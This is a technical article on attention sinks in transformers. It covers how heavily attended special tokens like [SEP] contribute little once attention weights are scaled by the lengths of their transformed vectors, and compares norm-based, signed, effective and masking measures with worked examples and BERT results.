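# Weighting attention by vector norms, and the small contributions of heavily attended special tokens

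## How attention combines tokens, and the heavy weights on special tokens

A transformer is a neural network that represents a text as a sequence of vectors, one for each token (a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark), and updates those vectors layer by layer. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the design for machine translation, and most large language models now use a version of it. Attention is the part of the network that moves information between tokens. Each layer contains several attention heads, and each head updates a token's vector by adding a weighted mixture of vectors from the tokens in the text.

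The weights in that mixture are easy to extract and plot, and researchers have often used them to judge which tokens matter to which. But in many trained transformers, the largest weights go to tokens with almost no meaning of their own, such as a marker between two paragraphs, a full stop, or whichever token comes first. How much these tokens contribute also depends on the length of their vectors, which the weights do not measure.

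### One attention head, step by step

Every token has a running vector, called the residual stream, to which each attention head and feed-forward layer adds its output. A head multiplies the running vector of token i by three learned matrices to get three shorter vectors: a query qᵢ, a key kᵢ and a value vector vᵢ. In the original transformer, the running vector had 512 dimensions, and each layer had eight heads, whose queries, keys and value vectors had 64 dimensions each.

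To update token i, the head takes the dot product of qᵢ with the key of every token j, which gives one score per token. It divides the scores by √d, where d is the number of dimensions of a key, because very large scores would leave training with almost no gradient to work with. A function called the softmax then turns the scores into attention weights:

αᵢⱼ = exp(qᵢ·kⱼ / √d) / Σₗ exp(qᵢ·kₗ / √d)

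The exponential makes every weight positive, and the division makes the weights for token i sum to 1. For three tokens with scores of 4, 1 and 0, the exponentials are about 54.6, 2.7 and 1, so the weights are about 0.936, 0.047 and 0.017. Lowering all three scores by ten would leave the weights unchanged, because they depend only on the differences between scores. The weights must sum to 1 even when no key matches the query well, so a head cannot lower every weight at once.

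With the weights in hand, the head adds up the value vectors:

oᵢ = Σⱼ αᵢⱼ vⱼ

The head multiplies oᵢ by an output matrix, which returns it to the width of the residual stream, and adds the result to the running vector of token i. (In the original design, a normalisation step then rescales the sum.) Vaswani and colleagues described this stage as joining the outputs of all the heads end to end and multiplying them by one large matrix. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) showed in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* that this is the same as giving each head its own output matrix and letting each add its result independently.

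Elhage and colleagues also stressed that a head has two separable parts. The queries and keys determine which tokens the head draws on, while the value and output matrices determine what it takes from them and how it writes that into the residual stream. The weight αᵢⱼ depends only on the queries and keys.

Attention heads add their output to the residual stream, so a head whose output is close to the zero vector leaves a token almost unchanged. The attention weights cannot all be zero, so the output is close to zero only if the vectors that receive weight are very short after the output matrix is applied, or if they cancel in the sum.

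BERT, a model that Google released in 2018 for representing text, lets every token attend to every other token. Models that generate text, such as GPT-2 and Llama, predict each token from the ones before it, so they set the scores of later tokens to minus infinity, which makes their weights zero. In these models, the first token is the only one that every token can attend to, and the first token can attend only to itself.

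### Special tokens and attention maps

Besides words and punctuation, most models receive special tokens that developers insert into the input. BERT's input opens with [CLS] and closes with [SEP], and if it consists of two texts, another [SEP] separates them. This format follows from BERT's two training tasks. In one, the model predicts words that the developers have masked out. In the other, it receives two passages and predicts whether the second followed the first in the source. As *The Elements of Differentiable Programming* (2024) describes, BERT makes that second prediction from the final vector of [CLS], while [SEP] only marks a boundary. Many text-generating models have a comparable marker, a beginning-of-text token that developers place ahead of a document.

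An attention map is the grid of one head's weights for one text, with a row for each token being updated and a column for each token attended to. Each row sums to 1, but a column can sum to anything from 0 to the number of tokens. The base-sized BERT has 12 layers of 12 heads, so each text yields 144 maps. Some maps are easy to read. A head that always attends to the previous token produces a diagonal line next to the main diagonal. A token that all tokens attend to heavily shows up as a vertical stripe.

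### Clark and colleagues on BERT

The question of what the stripes mean goes back largely to Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues' *What Does BERT Look At?* (2019). They ran 1,000 random Wikipedia segments through BERT-base and collected all the attention maps. Each segment held two consecutive paragraphs and at most 128 tokens, laid out as in BERT's training data ([CLS], first paragraph, [SEP], second paragraph, [SEP]) but with no words masked.

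Four of the 144 heads, in layers 2, 4, 7 and 8, put more than half of their attention on the previous token on average, and five others, all in layers 1 to 6, put more than half on the next token. Other heads followed grammatical relations. In head 10 of layer 8, direct objects attended to their verbs. On parsed newspaper text, the most heavily weighted word was the correct verb for 86.8% of direct objects, compared with 40.0% for a rule that always picks the word two places to the left.

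However, much of the attention went to a few tokens with little content. Heads in the early layers attended to [CLS], heads in the middle layers to [SEP], and heads in the deep layers to periods and commas. These tokens often received more than half of a head's total attention. In layers 6 to 10, [SEP] received over half of all attention. It occurs twice in a segment of about 128 tokens, so its share was more than thirty times the roughly 1.6% it would have received if attention were spread evenly.

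Clark and colleagues found a similar pattern in uncased BERT, which ignores capital letters, so the pattern is unlikely to be an accident of one training run. They noted that [CLS] and [SEP] are present in every input and never masked, and that periods and commas are the most common tokens apart from "the". A model could learn to rely on tokens that are nearly always there, but this doesn't explain what it uses them for.

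They considered two answers. The first was that [SEP] gathers information about its segment, which other tokens then collect by attending to it. If so, [SEP] should attend broadly over the segment, but when [SEP] is the token being updated, the heads put more than 90% of their attention on [SEP] itself and the other [SEP]. [CLS] in the last layer, by contrast, behaves much as a gathering token should. Its attention has an entropy of 3.89 nats, about the same as an even split over 49 tokens, which fits its use in predicting whether the second passage follows the first.

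Clark and colleagues' preferred explanation, offered as speculation, is that attention to [SEP] serves as a no-op, meaning that the head leaves the residual stream more or less unchanged when the pattern it specialises in is absent. In head 10 of layer 8, for example, direct objects attend to their verbs, while words that are not nouns, and so have no such verb to attend to, mostly attend to [SEP]. The evidence from individual heads comes from inspecting examples.

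As a quantitative test, Clark and colleagues computed the size of the gradient of the loss with respect to every attention weight. The loss here is the error in predicting masked words, which training reduces, and the gradient is the rate at which the loss changes when an attention weight changes slightly. From layer 5 onwards, where attention to [SEP] also becomes high, the gradients for attention to [SEP] become very small. They concluded that attending more or less to [SEP] does not substantially change BERT's outputs, as the no-op hypothesis predicts.

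The small gradients support a slightly narrower conclusion, that [SEP]'s own contribution hardly matters. They don't show that a head could attend less to [SEP] without consequence. Each gradient measures the effect of changing one attention weight while the others stay fixed, but in a working head the weights must sum to 1. Any weight taken from [SEP] has to go to other tokens, whose vectors may change the output a good deal. If the no-op hypothesis is right, attending less to [SEP] would have consequences, because [SEP] is useful only for keeping weight away from the other tokens. A gradient also describes only small changes, so it doesn't predict the effect of deleting the token.

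### The same pattern in language models

Text-generating models show the same pattern, with the first token in place of [SEP]. Two months before the BERT study, *Visualizing Attention in Transformer-Based Language Representation Models* (2019) reported that many heads in GPT-2 put all their attention on the first token, apparently when the text lacks the linguistic property that the head responds to. The paper suggested adding a dedicated null position to receive this attention, mainly to make the attention maps easier to interpret.

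Vig and Belinkov (2019), in *Analyzing the Structure of Attention in a Transformer Language Model*, measured attention to the first token of each sentence in the small version of GPT-2, using sentences from Wikipedia. The first token received 57% of attention on average and over 97% in some heads, but little from heads in the initial layers. Vig and Belinkov called this "null attention" and removed it before analysing the rest because they considered it uninformative. This was practical for a study of grammar, but it assumes that a token that heads attend to by default contributes nothing of interest.

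Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*, found that language models running on very long streams of text broke down once the first few tokens dropped out of memory. They called these tokens attention sinks, and the name stuck. In Llama-2-7B, they measured how much attention the 4,096th token of a text gave to the first, averaged over 256 texts. The share was high, often more than half, in every layer except the bottom two. They also found that [SEP] received disproportionate attention in most layers of BERT, and took this to be the same phenomenon.

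Their explanation starts from the softmax, which makes a head's attention weights sum to 1. A head with no good match must still put that weight somewhere, and training leads it to use a token that is always available. In a text-generating model, the earliest tokens are available to the most positions. Llama-2 suggests that the sink need not be a special token. Its developers put a beginning-of-text token ahead of each paragraph before cutting the text into training chunks, so the first position in a chunk mostly held an arbitrary token. Xiao and colleagues think this is why Llama-2 uses several initial tokens as sinks instead of one.

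An attention sink is a token that draws a very large share of attention from many other tokens, whatever its meaning. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of over 200 studies, defines a sink formally as a token whose column of the attention map sums to more than some large multiple of the average column total. The average is always 1, because every row sums to 1, but the choice of multiple is partly a matter of convention. [SEP] receives over half of the attention in BERT's middle layers, so the two [SEP] tokens in a 128-token segment have an average column total of more than 32. That is far above 1 but short of the survey's example threshold of 1,000, which no token can exceed in a text of 1,000 tokens or fewer.

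Su and colleagues also require a sink to contribute little in meaning or to the task. This definition assumes something that needs to be measured, so it is safer to define a sink by its attention weights alone.

The weights alone are not enough to answer that question, because a weight gives the fraction of a value vector that the head takes, not the vector's length. Clark and colleagues' gradients do depend on the vector, but they reflect both its length and its direction. By the chain rule, the gradient of the loss with respect to αᵢⱼ is the dot product of vⱼ with the gradient of the loss with respect to oᵢ. The gradient for αᵢⱼ can be small because vⱼ is short, or because vⱼ is long but points in a direction that barely affects the loss.

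Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, argued that heavy attention to [SEP] has puzzlingly little effect only when vector length is ignored. They proposed norm-based analysis, which measures the weight and the vector's length together. Norm-weighted attention, the weight multiplied by that length, can reverse the ranking that the weights alone give. In the example of three tokens above, suppose the first token's vector has a length of 0.1 and the second's a length of 4. The first token then contributes a vector of length 0.094 and the second a vector of length 0.188, twice as much, even though the first has nearly all the attention weight.

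## Weighting attention by vector norms: the algebra and its limits

Norm-weighted attention comes from a small rearrangement of the formula for a head's output. Kobayashi and colleagues started from the version that includes every matrix. To update token i, the head computes

yᵢ = (Σⱼ αᵢⱼ v(xⱼ)) W_O, where v(x) = xW_V + b_V

Here xⱼ is the vector of token j as it enters the attention layer. The matrix W_V and the bias b_V produce the value vector (a bias is a fixed vector that the model learns in training and adds every time), and W_O is the head's output matrix. Multiplying a sum by a matrix gives the same result as multiplying each term separately and then adding, so W_O can move inside the sum:

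yᵢ = Σⱼ αᵢⱼ f(xⱼ), where f(x) = (xW_V + b_V) W_O

A token's transformed vector, f(x), is what the head would add to the residual stream if it gave that token all its attention. The rearrangement is exact, so the head's output is a weighted average of the transformed vectors, with each token contributing one term, αᵢⱼf(xⱼ).

Norm-weighted attention is the attention weight times the length of the transformed vector, which equals the length of the weighted vector, ‖αᵢⱼf(xⱼ)‖. It can rank tokens differently from the attention weights only if the transformed vectors in a head vary in length.

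Unlike attention weights, these lengths don't sum to 1. Dividing each by their total gives shares, which are easier to compare with the weights. But the shares sum to 100% even in a head that adds almost nothing to the residual stream, so determining whether a head is performing a no-op requires the length of its whole output.

### Measuring length after the output matrix

The length of a value vector is partly arbitrary. Doubling every entry of W_V and b_V and halving every entry of W_O would make all the value vectors twice as long without changing the model's output. Measuring the vector after the output matrix avoids this problem, although measuring the value vector itself would be simpler.

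That change would at least affect every token equally, but others would not. Suppose one token has the value vector (1, 0) and another has (0, 1), so both vectors have the same length. Multiplying the first coordinate of every value vector by ten, and dividing the matching row of W_O by ten, again leaves the model's behaviour unchanged, but it makes the first token's value vector ten times as long as the second's. Kobayashi and colleagues avoid this problem by measuring length after applying W_O, because the transformed vectors stay the same.

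TransformerLens is a software library for studying the internals of language models. Following Elhage and colleagues, the documentation for its *transformer_lens.weight_processing* module also describes queries, keys and values as somewhat arbitrary intermediate terms, because only the products of the matrices determine a head's behaviour. The library includes an experimental function that rewrites each head so that W_O acts as a rotation. A rotation preserves length, so the value vector and the head's contribution then have the same length. In a model as released, the two lengths can differ. A very short value vector at a sink is still good evidence of a short transformed vector, unless W_O stretches the sink's direction far more than other directions.

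Even after the output matrix is applied, a vector's length is an imperfect measure of its effect, because later layers don't respond equally to every direction in the residual stream. For example, in models that use layer normalisation, adding the same number to every coordinate changes nothing downstream, because the normalisation subtracts the average of the coordinates before the next layer uses the vector. By default, TransformerLens removes this shared component from the matrices that write to the residual stream. Without that step, the norm of f(x) includes it.

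### Several heads at once

A layer adds the outputs of all its heads, so one token can contribute to another through several heads. Kobayashi and colleagues therefore add the token's terms across heads before taking the norm, which gives ‖Σₕ αʰfʰ(x)‖, where h indexes the heads. This differs from taking the norm of each head's term separately and adding the results.

For example, suppose one head takes (−0.32, −0.24) from [SEP], a vector of length 0.40, and another takes (0.24, 0.18), of length 0.30. The lengths add up to 0.70, but the vectors add up to (−0.08, −0.06), which has a length of only 0.10. The 0.70 measures how much the individual heads take from [SEP], and the 0.10 measures how much [SEP] contributes to the layer as a whole. If twelve heads instead each take the same short vector, their sum is twelve times as long as that vector.

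Kobayashi and colleagues used the norm of the sum to match words across languages in a translation model. But their layer-by-layer figures for BERT average the norms of the separate heads, so they don't reflect any cancellation between heads.

### A worked example

The table shows how a hypothetical attention head updates one token in a text made up of the three tokens [SEP], "bank" and "the". The head's transformed vectors have only two dimensions.

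| Token | Weight α | f(x) | ‖f(x)‖ | Term αf(x) | ‖αf(x)‖ | Share of total length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| [SEP] | 0.80 | (−0.4, −0.3) | 0.5 | (−0.32, −0.24) | 0.40 | 32% |
| "bank" | 0.15 | (4, 3) | 5 | (0.60, 0.45) | 0.75 | 60% |
| "the" | 0.05 | (0, 2) | 2 | (0, 0.10) | 0.10 | 8% |

An attention map would show the head attending mostly to [SEP]. The norm-weighted attention to "bank" is nearly twice that to [SEP], because the vector for "bank" is ten times as long.

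The terms add up to the head's output, (0.28, 0.31), which has a length of 0.42. Their individual lengths add up to 1.25, about three times as much, so most of what the tokens supply must cancel. The cancellation comes from [SEP], whose vector points exactly opposite to that of "bank" and whose term offsets more than half of the term for "bank". The 32% share is based on lengths, which have no direction, so it can't show whether [SEP] adds to the output or cancels part of it.

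### Signed contributions

Cunningham and Cirone (2026), in *Contribution Weights*, proposed a measure that includes direction. The signed contribution of token j is

cᵢⱼ = ⟨yᵢ, αᵢⱼf(xⱼ)⟩ / ‖yᵢ‖²

The angle brackets stand for the dot product, which is positive when two vectors point in broadly the same direction, negative when they point in broadly opposite directions, and zero when they are at right angles. The measure is the component of the token's term along the output's direction, divided by the output's length. The terms add up to the output, so the signed contributions sum to 1.

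In the example, the signed contributions are −0.94 for [SEP], 1.76 for "bank" and 0.18 for "the", so "bank" supplies 176% of the output's length and [SEP] subtracts 94%. Cunningham and Cirone also show that each signed contribution is the product of the attention weight, the length of the transformed vector relative to the output, and the cosine of the angle between them. For [SEP], these are 0.80, 1.20 and −0.98. Norm-weighted attention uses the weight and the length but omits the cosine.

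They also define a version for whole layers, which compares each head's terms with the combined output of all the heads. A token can therefore contribute positively to a head's output but negatively to the layer's.

Signed contributions divide by the squared length of the output, so they are undefined when the output is zero and extreme when it is close to zero, which is the case the no-op hypothesis concerns. Suppose that the head gives [SEP] a weight of 0.90, "bank" a weight of 0.10, and "the" no weight. The [SEP] term has length 0.45 and the "bank" term has length 0.50 in the opposite direction, leaving an output of length 0.05. The signed contributions are then −9 for [SEP] and 10 for "bank".

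Signed contributions also miss cancellation at right angles to the output. If two tokens supply (1, 5) and (1, −5), the output is (2, 0) and each token gets a signed contribution of 0.5. Yet deleting either token would leave an output more than twice as long, pointing in a very different direction. Signed contributions describe how the sum divides along the output's direction, but they don't generally predict what happens when a token is removed.

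### Effective attention

Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On Identifiability in Transformers*, removed the part of the attention weights that can't affect the output. When a text has more tokens than a value vector has dimensions (64 in BERT), infinitely many sets of weights produce the same output, because some combinations of transformed vectors add up to zero. Effective attention is what remains of the weights after subtracting their projection onto those combinations. In BERT's middle layers, this made the peak at [SEP] disappear. Kobayashi and colleagues noted that, unlike their own method, effective attention is identical to ordinary attention in short texts and only distinguishes weight that cancels from weight that doesn't, without scaling by vector length. Effective attention weights can also be negative and need not sum to 1, so *On Explaining with Attention Matrices* (2024)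 proposed an alternative that keeps the weights a probability distribution. Bhardwaj, Majumder and colleagues (2021), in *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification*, objected that a head can't produce every alternative set of weights, because its queries and keys have a limited number of dimensions. They concluded that attention weights are closer to unique than Brunner and colleagues had suggested, but still not unique.

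The worked example has three tokens and two dimensions, so one combination of the token vectors sums to zero: ten parts [SEP] to one part "bank". Removing this combination from the attention weights leaves the output unchanged and gives effective weights of about −0.007 for [SEP], 0.069 for "bank" and 0.050 for "the". The weight of [SEP] is now close to zero, as it was in BERT. However, "the" has almost three-quarters of the weight of "bank", although the vector it adds to the output is less than a seventh as long.

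### Zeroing a vector and masking a token

There are two ways to test what the head would do without [SEP]. *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026), a study of vision transformers, distinguishes them. The first replaces the token's vector with zero and leaves all the attention weights unchanged. The second masks the token, so that it receives no weight, and scales up the remaining weights so that they sum to 1.

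In the example, zeroing the vector of [SEP] removes its term and leaves (0.60, 0.55), with length 0.81. The output roughly doubles in length because the [SEP] term had been opposing the "bank" term. The old and new outputs are 0.40 apart, which is the norm-weighted attention of [SEP]. In general, a token's norm-weighted attention is how far a head's output moves when the token's vector is set to zero and the attention weights stay fixed.

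Masking [SEP] has a much larger effect. The weight on "bank" rises from 0.15 to 0.75, and the weight on "the" rises from 0.05 to 0.25. The output becomes (3, 2.75), with a length of 4.07, nearly ten times the original. The vectors for these two tokens were already long, and only the 80% of weight on [SEP] kept them from dominating the residual stream.

A little algebra shows what drives this effect. If s is the masked token, then masking changes the output by

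αₛ / (1 − αₛ) × (y − f(xₛ))

With a weight of 0.80, the fraction is 4, and with a weight of 0.99 it is 99. Neither figure depends on the length of the sink's vector. If the vector of [SEP] were exactly zero, its norm-weighted attention would also be zero. Zeroing the vector would then leave the output unchanged, but masking [SEP] at a weight of 0.80 would still make the output five times as long.

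A token with a short vector can therefore be indispensable. Norm-weighted attention measures only what a token itself adds, so it misses the token's effect on how much other tokens can add, which may be a sink's main effect. In a small model that Fesser and colleagues trained to perform a no-op on some tokens, zeroing the sink's vector barely changed the error, but masking the sink increased the error nearly eightfold.

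### The sink as a gate

The effect of a sink on the other tokens has a simple form. Separate the sink's term from the rest, and write ȳ for the output the head would produce if it masked the sink, (3, 2.75) in the example. Then

y = αₛf(xₛ) + (1 − αₛ)ȳ

If the sink's vector is zero, the first term disappears and the output is (1 − αₛ)ȳ. With a weight of 0.80 on the sink, the head adds (0.60, 0.55) to the residual stream, one fifth of what it would add with no weight on the sink. The sink thus acts as a gate, scaling the head's mixture of the other tokens by 1 − αₛ without changing its proportions.

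Fu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers*, derive this gate and show that it can be written with the sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), which turns any number into one between 0 and 1:

1 − αₛ = σ(L − s)

Here s is the sink's score before the softmax, and L is the logarithm of the summed exponentials of all the other scores. In the worked example, L − s is about −1.39, which gives a gate of 0.20. Raising the score of [SEP] by 1 would reduce the gate to 0.08, and lowering the score by 1 would increase the gate to 0.40.

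Some newer models have an explicit gate. As Fu and colleagues describe, Qwen3-Next multiplies each head's output by a sigmoid computed from the vector of the token being updated. A sink's gate also depends on the other tokens the head could attend to. If the score of "bank" rose by 2 while the other scores stayed the same, the weight on [SEP] would fall from 0.80 to 0.41, and the gate would open to 0.59. A good match therefore opens the gate without a separate signal that a relevant token has appeared.

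This dependence is a problem in long texts, where many poor matches can together keep the gate open. If every token except the sink has a score of 0, the sink's score must be about 9.2 to keep the gate at 0.01 with 100 other tokens, and about 11.5 with 1,000.

GPT-OSS, a family of open-weight models from OpenAI, gives each head a learned number that enters the softmax like the score of an extra token but has no vector attached. This makes the gate exact. In ordinary models the gate is only approximate, because the sinks' vectors are short but not zero. *One Token Is Enough* (Zhang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) compared value vectors in two diffusion language models, which generate text by filling in masked tokens over several rounds. The sinks' value vectors had average lengths of 2.36 in LLaDA and 3.15 in Dream, compared with 7.60 and 7.79 for other tokens.

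A sink can still contribute substantially to the output when its vector is about a third as long as those of other tokens. Suppose a sink with LLaDA's average length receives a weight of 0.80. Its weighted vector has a length of 1.89. The other tokens share a weight of 0.20, so with vectors of average length they can supply at most 1.52, even if they all point the same way. This comparison is rough because the lengths are measured before the output matrix is applied. The sink's share of the output grows with its weight. If it receives all the weight, the head's output is f(xₛ), which is zero only if the sink's vector is zero.

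### The choice of origin

A head that outputs the same vector whenever it has nothing to contribute is also doing nothing in one sense, since later layers can learn to compensate for that vector. This is hard to distinguish from an output of zero because the model's arithmetic doesn't determine which output counts as zero.

Suppose we add the same vector c to every token's transformed vector. The attention weights sum to 1, so the head's output changes by c, whatever the individual weights are. The layer adds an output bias, b_O, to the sum of its heads' outputs, so subtracting c from b_O cancels the change and leaves the model's output the same.

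With c = (0.4, 0.3) in the worked example, the vector of [SEP] becomes (0, 0), "bank" becomes (4.4, 3.3) and "the" becomes (0.4, 2.3). The weighted sum is now (0.68, 0.61), and the new output bias brings it back to (0.28, 0.31). But the norm-weighted share of [SEP] falls from 32% to 0, while "bank" has 88% and "the" has 12%. The signed contribution of [SEP] also changes, from −0.94 to 0. A shift of (−4, −3) would instead put the vector of "bank" at zero and give [SEP] a share of 96%, again without changing the model's output.

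The problem arises in practice because the value bias b_V shifts every transformed vector by the same amount, b_V W_O. The attention weights always sum to 1, so the bias always adds b_V W_O to the head's output. By default, TransformerLens moves the value biases of all the heads into the output bias, on the grounds that their effect is constant and makes individual heads harder to interpret.

Kobayashi and colleagues leave out the output bias b_O because adding a fixed vector does not affect how tokens interact, but they keep the value bias b_V inside f(x). Their argument for leaving out b_O applies equally well to b_V. Two people who measure norm-weighted attention in the same BERT model can therefore get different numbers if only one of them first moves b_V out of f(x).

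A model without value biases may still have a hidden shift of this kind. Layer normalisation often adds a learned bias to each token's vector before the attention layer, and W_V turns that bias into a constant part of every value vector. TransformerLens creates value biases to hold this constant for models such as GPT-Neo, which have none of their own.

GPT-OSS is an exception to the algebra. In a technical note, gokamoda (2026) points out that the weights on its actual tokens sum to 1 − αₛ rather than to 1, where αₛ is the weight on the extra score. The value bias then contributes (1 − αₛ) b_V W_O, which changes from token to token, so a fixed output bias cannot replace it. In the example, if [SEP] were such an extra score with no vector, adding (0.4, 0.3) to the vectors of "bank" and "the" would change the output by only (0.08, 0.06), and this change would vary with the weight on [SEP].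 Zero is a meaningful origin in these models because the head's output approaches zero as αₛ approaches 1.

For ordinary models, some quantities are the same for every choice of origin. The difference between two transformed vectors is one, because a shift moves both equally. This allows an exact version of the gate, which holds whether or not the sink's vector is short:

y − f(xₛ) = (1 − αₛ)(ȳ − f(xₛ))

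The head outputs the sink's vector by default, and the gate controls how far the other tokens can move the output away from it. In the example, the output differs from the vector of [SEP] by (0.68, 0.61), one fifth of what the difference would be if the head masked [SEP].

The effect of zeroing, unlike that of masking, depends on the choice of origin. In the original version, zeroing the vector of [SEP] doubled the length of the output. After the shift by (0.4, 0.3), that vector is already zero, so zeroing it changes nothing. The result of a zeroing experiment on a model with biases therefore depends partly on how the software stores the biases.

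Whether the resting point is constant depends on the model. In a text-generating model, the first token can attend only to itself, so nothing later in the text can alter its vectors. If every text opens with the same beginning-of-text token, each head has the same resting point in every text, and an output bias could absorb it. In BERT, every token can attend to every other, so the vector of [SEP] may vary with the text. Clark and colleagues found that [SEP] attends mainly to itself and the other [SEP], so its vector probably varies less than most. Any part that varies carries information about the text, and no choice of origin can remove it.

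A no-op can mean an output near zero or an output near some constant. The first leaves the residual stream nearly unchanged, while the second adds roughly the same vector each time. That constant carries no information about the text, but it could still matter to later layers, which were trained with it present.

### How short the sink's vector must be

A head can produce a near-zero output without a short vector at the sink, if the other tokens cancel it. How far they can do so depends on how much weight they have. Fesser and colleagues prove a bound. If a sink receives at least 1 − ε of a head's attention, and the length of the output is at most δ, then

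‖f(xₛ)‖ ≤ (δ + εV_max) / (1 − ε)

where V_max is the length of the longest transformed vector. The proof takes two steps. The sink's term equals the output minus the terms of all the other tokens, so its length is at most δ plus their combined length. The other tokens share a weight of at most ε, so their combined length is at most εV_max. Dividing by the sink's weight, which is at least 1 − ε, gives the bound.

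The table shows the bound when the longest vector has a length of 5, as in the worked example, and the output has a length of at most 0.1.

| Sink's minimum share of attention | Greatest possible length of its vector |
|---|---|
| 50% | 5.20 |
| 80% | 1.38 |
| 95% | 0.37 |
| 99% | 0.15 |

If the sink receives 99% of the attention weight, its vector must be very short. At 50%, the bound is useless because it exceeds the length of the longest vector. The worked example falls in between, with 80% of the weight on [SEP] and an output of length 0.42. There the bound on the length of the [SEP] vector is 1.77, and the actual length is 0.5.

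Vig and Belinkov found that the first token received 57% of attention on average in GPT-2. At that weight, a head could have an output of exactly zero even if the first token's vector were three quarters as long as the longest one. A heavily attended token's weight must be close to 1, as it was in some of GPT-2's heads, before a zero output implies that the token's vector is short.

Fesser and colleagues' small model is close to that limit. When it should perform a no-op, it gives the sink 99.29% of its attention on average. After the output matrix, the sink's vector has an average length of 0.063, compared with 7.872 for other tokens. The same reasoning works in reverse, because the output can't be longer than the sink's vector plus εV_max. If we use these averages in place of the exact values, the output's length is at most about 0.12, or 1.5% of the length of an ordinary vector.

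The bound assumes that a no-op is an output of zero, so it also depends on the choice of origin. If a head instead outputs some constant vector c when it does nothing, the same proof applies with every length measured from c. A strong sink's vector must then be close to c, even if c is far from zero.

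## Measurements in BERT

Kobayashi and colleagues tested norm-weighted attention on uncased BERT-base. They used 992 Wikipedia sequences that Clark and colleagues had released, with at most 128 tokens each and an average of 122. For each of the model's 144 heads, they collected the attention weights and the norm-weighted attention. They sorted the attended tokens into four categories: [CLS], [SEP], periods and commas, and all other tokens.

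### Contributions layer by layer

The attention weights matched Clark and colleagues' results, with heavy attention to [CLS], [SEP] and punctuation. In norm-weighted attention, however, these tokens generally contribute little, and ordinary tokens supply most of the total length of the weighted vectors. Kobayashi and colleagues considered this more intuitive, because [SEP] and commas provide little information about the masked word.

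Both results are category totals, and the categories differ greatly in size, with two [SEP] tokens and roughly 110 ordinary ones in a text. The totals also add up vector lengths, so they don't account for cancellation. Suppose a head splits 60% of its attention between two [SEP] tokens with the same transformed vector, of length 0.5, and spreads the other 40% evenly over 110 ordinary tokens with vectors of length 5. The norm-weighted totals are 0.3 for [SEP] and 2.0 for the ordinary tokens. But if the ordinary vectors point in unrelated directions, they mostly cancel, and their weighted sum has a length of only about 0.19, compared with 0.3 for [SEP].

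In that case, [SEP] would supply more of the head's output than all the ordinary tokens together. The output would still have a length of only about 0.36, so the head would be close to a no-op. Cancellation is probably weaker in heads that concentrate on a few words, but a small category total still doesn't show that [SEP] is a minor part of the output.

### Weights and vector lengths

The no-op hypothesis did not explain how a head could give [SEP] most of its attention but take almost nothing from it. Kobayashi and colleagues proposed that the transformed vector of [SEP] is short when its attention weight is large. They measured this relationship with Spearman's rank correlation, which compares the order of two sets of values. It is 1 if the orders match, −1 if they are opposite and 0 if they are unrelated.

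| Token category | Approximate number per text | Rank correlation between α and ‖f(x)‖ |
|---|---|---|
| [SEP] | 2 | −0.69 |
| [CLS] | 1 | −0.34 |
| Periods and commas | 10 | −0.25 |
| Other tokens | 110 | −0.06 |

The paper describes attention weight and vector length as "highly inversely correlated" for [CLS], [SEP] and punctuation, but the correlation is strong only for [SEP]. Averages for each head also show this pattern for [SEP], with larger weights going with shorter vectors in almost all heads.

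The paper is inconsistent about which quantity was correlated with the weights. It is the length of the transformed vector, ‖f(x)‖, in the table's caption, but norm-weighted attention, ‖αf(x)‖, in the appendix. The negative correlations fit the caption, because norm-weighted attention includes the weight as a factor and so normally rises with it. For ordinary tokens, whose vectors differ fairly little in length, the correlation between norm-weighted attention and the weight would be close to 1 instead of −0.06.

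The appendix also describes averaging over all the tokens being updated, but this doesn't match the size of the dataset. The table lists 17,443,296 values for [CLS], one for every combination of the 144 heads and the 121,134 tokens being updated.

The correlation for [SEP] supports the no-op reading because it isn't mathematically necessary. A head computes its weights and its value vectors with separate matrices, so it could easily combine a large weight with a long vector. Heads that attend heavily to [SEP] would then add a large vector to most tokens. Training seems to have produced heads without that combination, as expected if the purpose of attending to [SEP] is to add little.

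A head's transformed vector for a [SEP] token depends only on that token, so within one text its length is the same whichever token the head is updating. The correlation must therefore come from differences between heads, between texts and between the two [SEP] tokens, not between a head's active and inactive states. It shows that heads attending heavily to [SEP] tend to have short vectors for it. Part of the correlation could also come from depth, if the layers that attend most to [SEP] produce shorter vectors in general. The near-zero correlation for ordinary tokens makes this less likely, but comparing [SEP] with other tokens in the same head would be a better test.

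A rank correlation also doesn't measure how short the vectors are. If three heads gave [SEP] weights of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, and its vectors had lengths of 5.0, 4.9 and 4.8, the correlation would be −1, but the contributions would be 0.50, 2.45 and 4.32, so the head with the largest weight would still add the most. The small norm-weighted totals rule out such an extreme case in BERT, and they are better evidence for the no-op reading than the correlation.

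The hypothesis concerns the length of a head's whole output, which neither result measures. A direct test on head 10 of layer 8, for example, would compare the length of its output for direct objects with the length of its output for words that mostly attend to [SEP]. Even a short output might matter. *On the Nature of Attention Sink that Shapes Decoding Strategy in Omni-LLMs* (2026) argues that a low norm does not imply irrelevance, because a sink can add a shared term to the outputs of nearly all tokens.

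*A Primer in BERTology* (2020), a survey of research on BERT, noted that many studies left out special tokens and looked only at attention between words. It warned that this is unjustified if attention to special tokens matters when the model runs. Kobayashi and colleagues' results suggest that leaving out [SEP] omits little of each head's output, but it does hide how much the head reduces the contributions of other tokens.

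### Why the vectors differ in length

Kobayashi and colleagues measured how much the transformed vectors in a head vary in length. The coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) was 0.22 on average, so a typical vector is between 0.78 and 1.22 times the mean length.

A vector at the top of this modest range is about 1.6 times as long as one at the bottom, so length can reverse the ranking of two such tokens only if their attention weights differ by less than a factor of 1.6. Attention weights often differ by much more. For most pairs of ordinary words, the weights are therefore a reasonable guide to which contributes more, and findings such as the link between direct objects and verbs probably still hold after correcting for length. The correction matters most for special tokens, which combine very large weights with unusually short vectors.

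The variation in transformed length could come from the vectors that enter the attention layer or from what the head does to them. The entering vectors vary less in length, with an average coefficient of variation of 0.12, probably because layer normalisation has just rescaled them. If the two sources were independent, differences in the entering vectors would account for roughly 30% of the variance.

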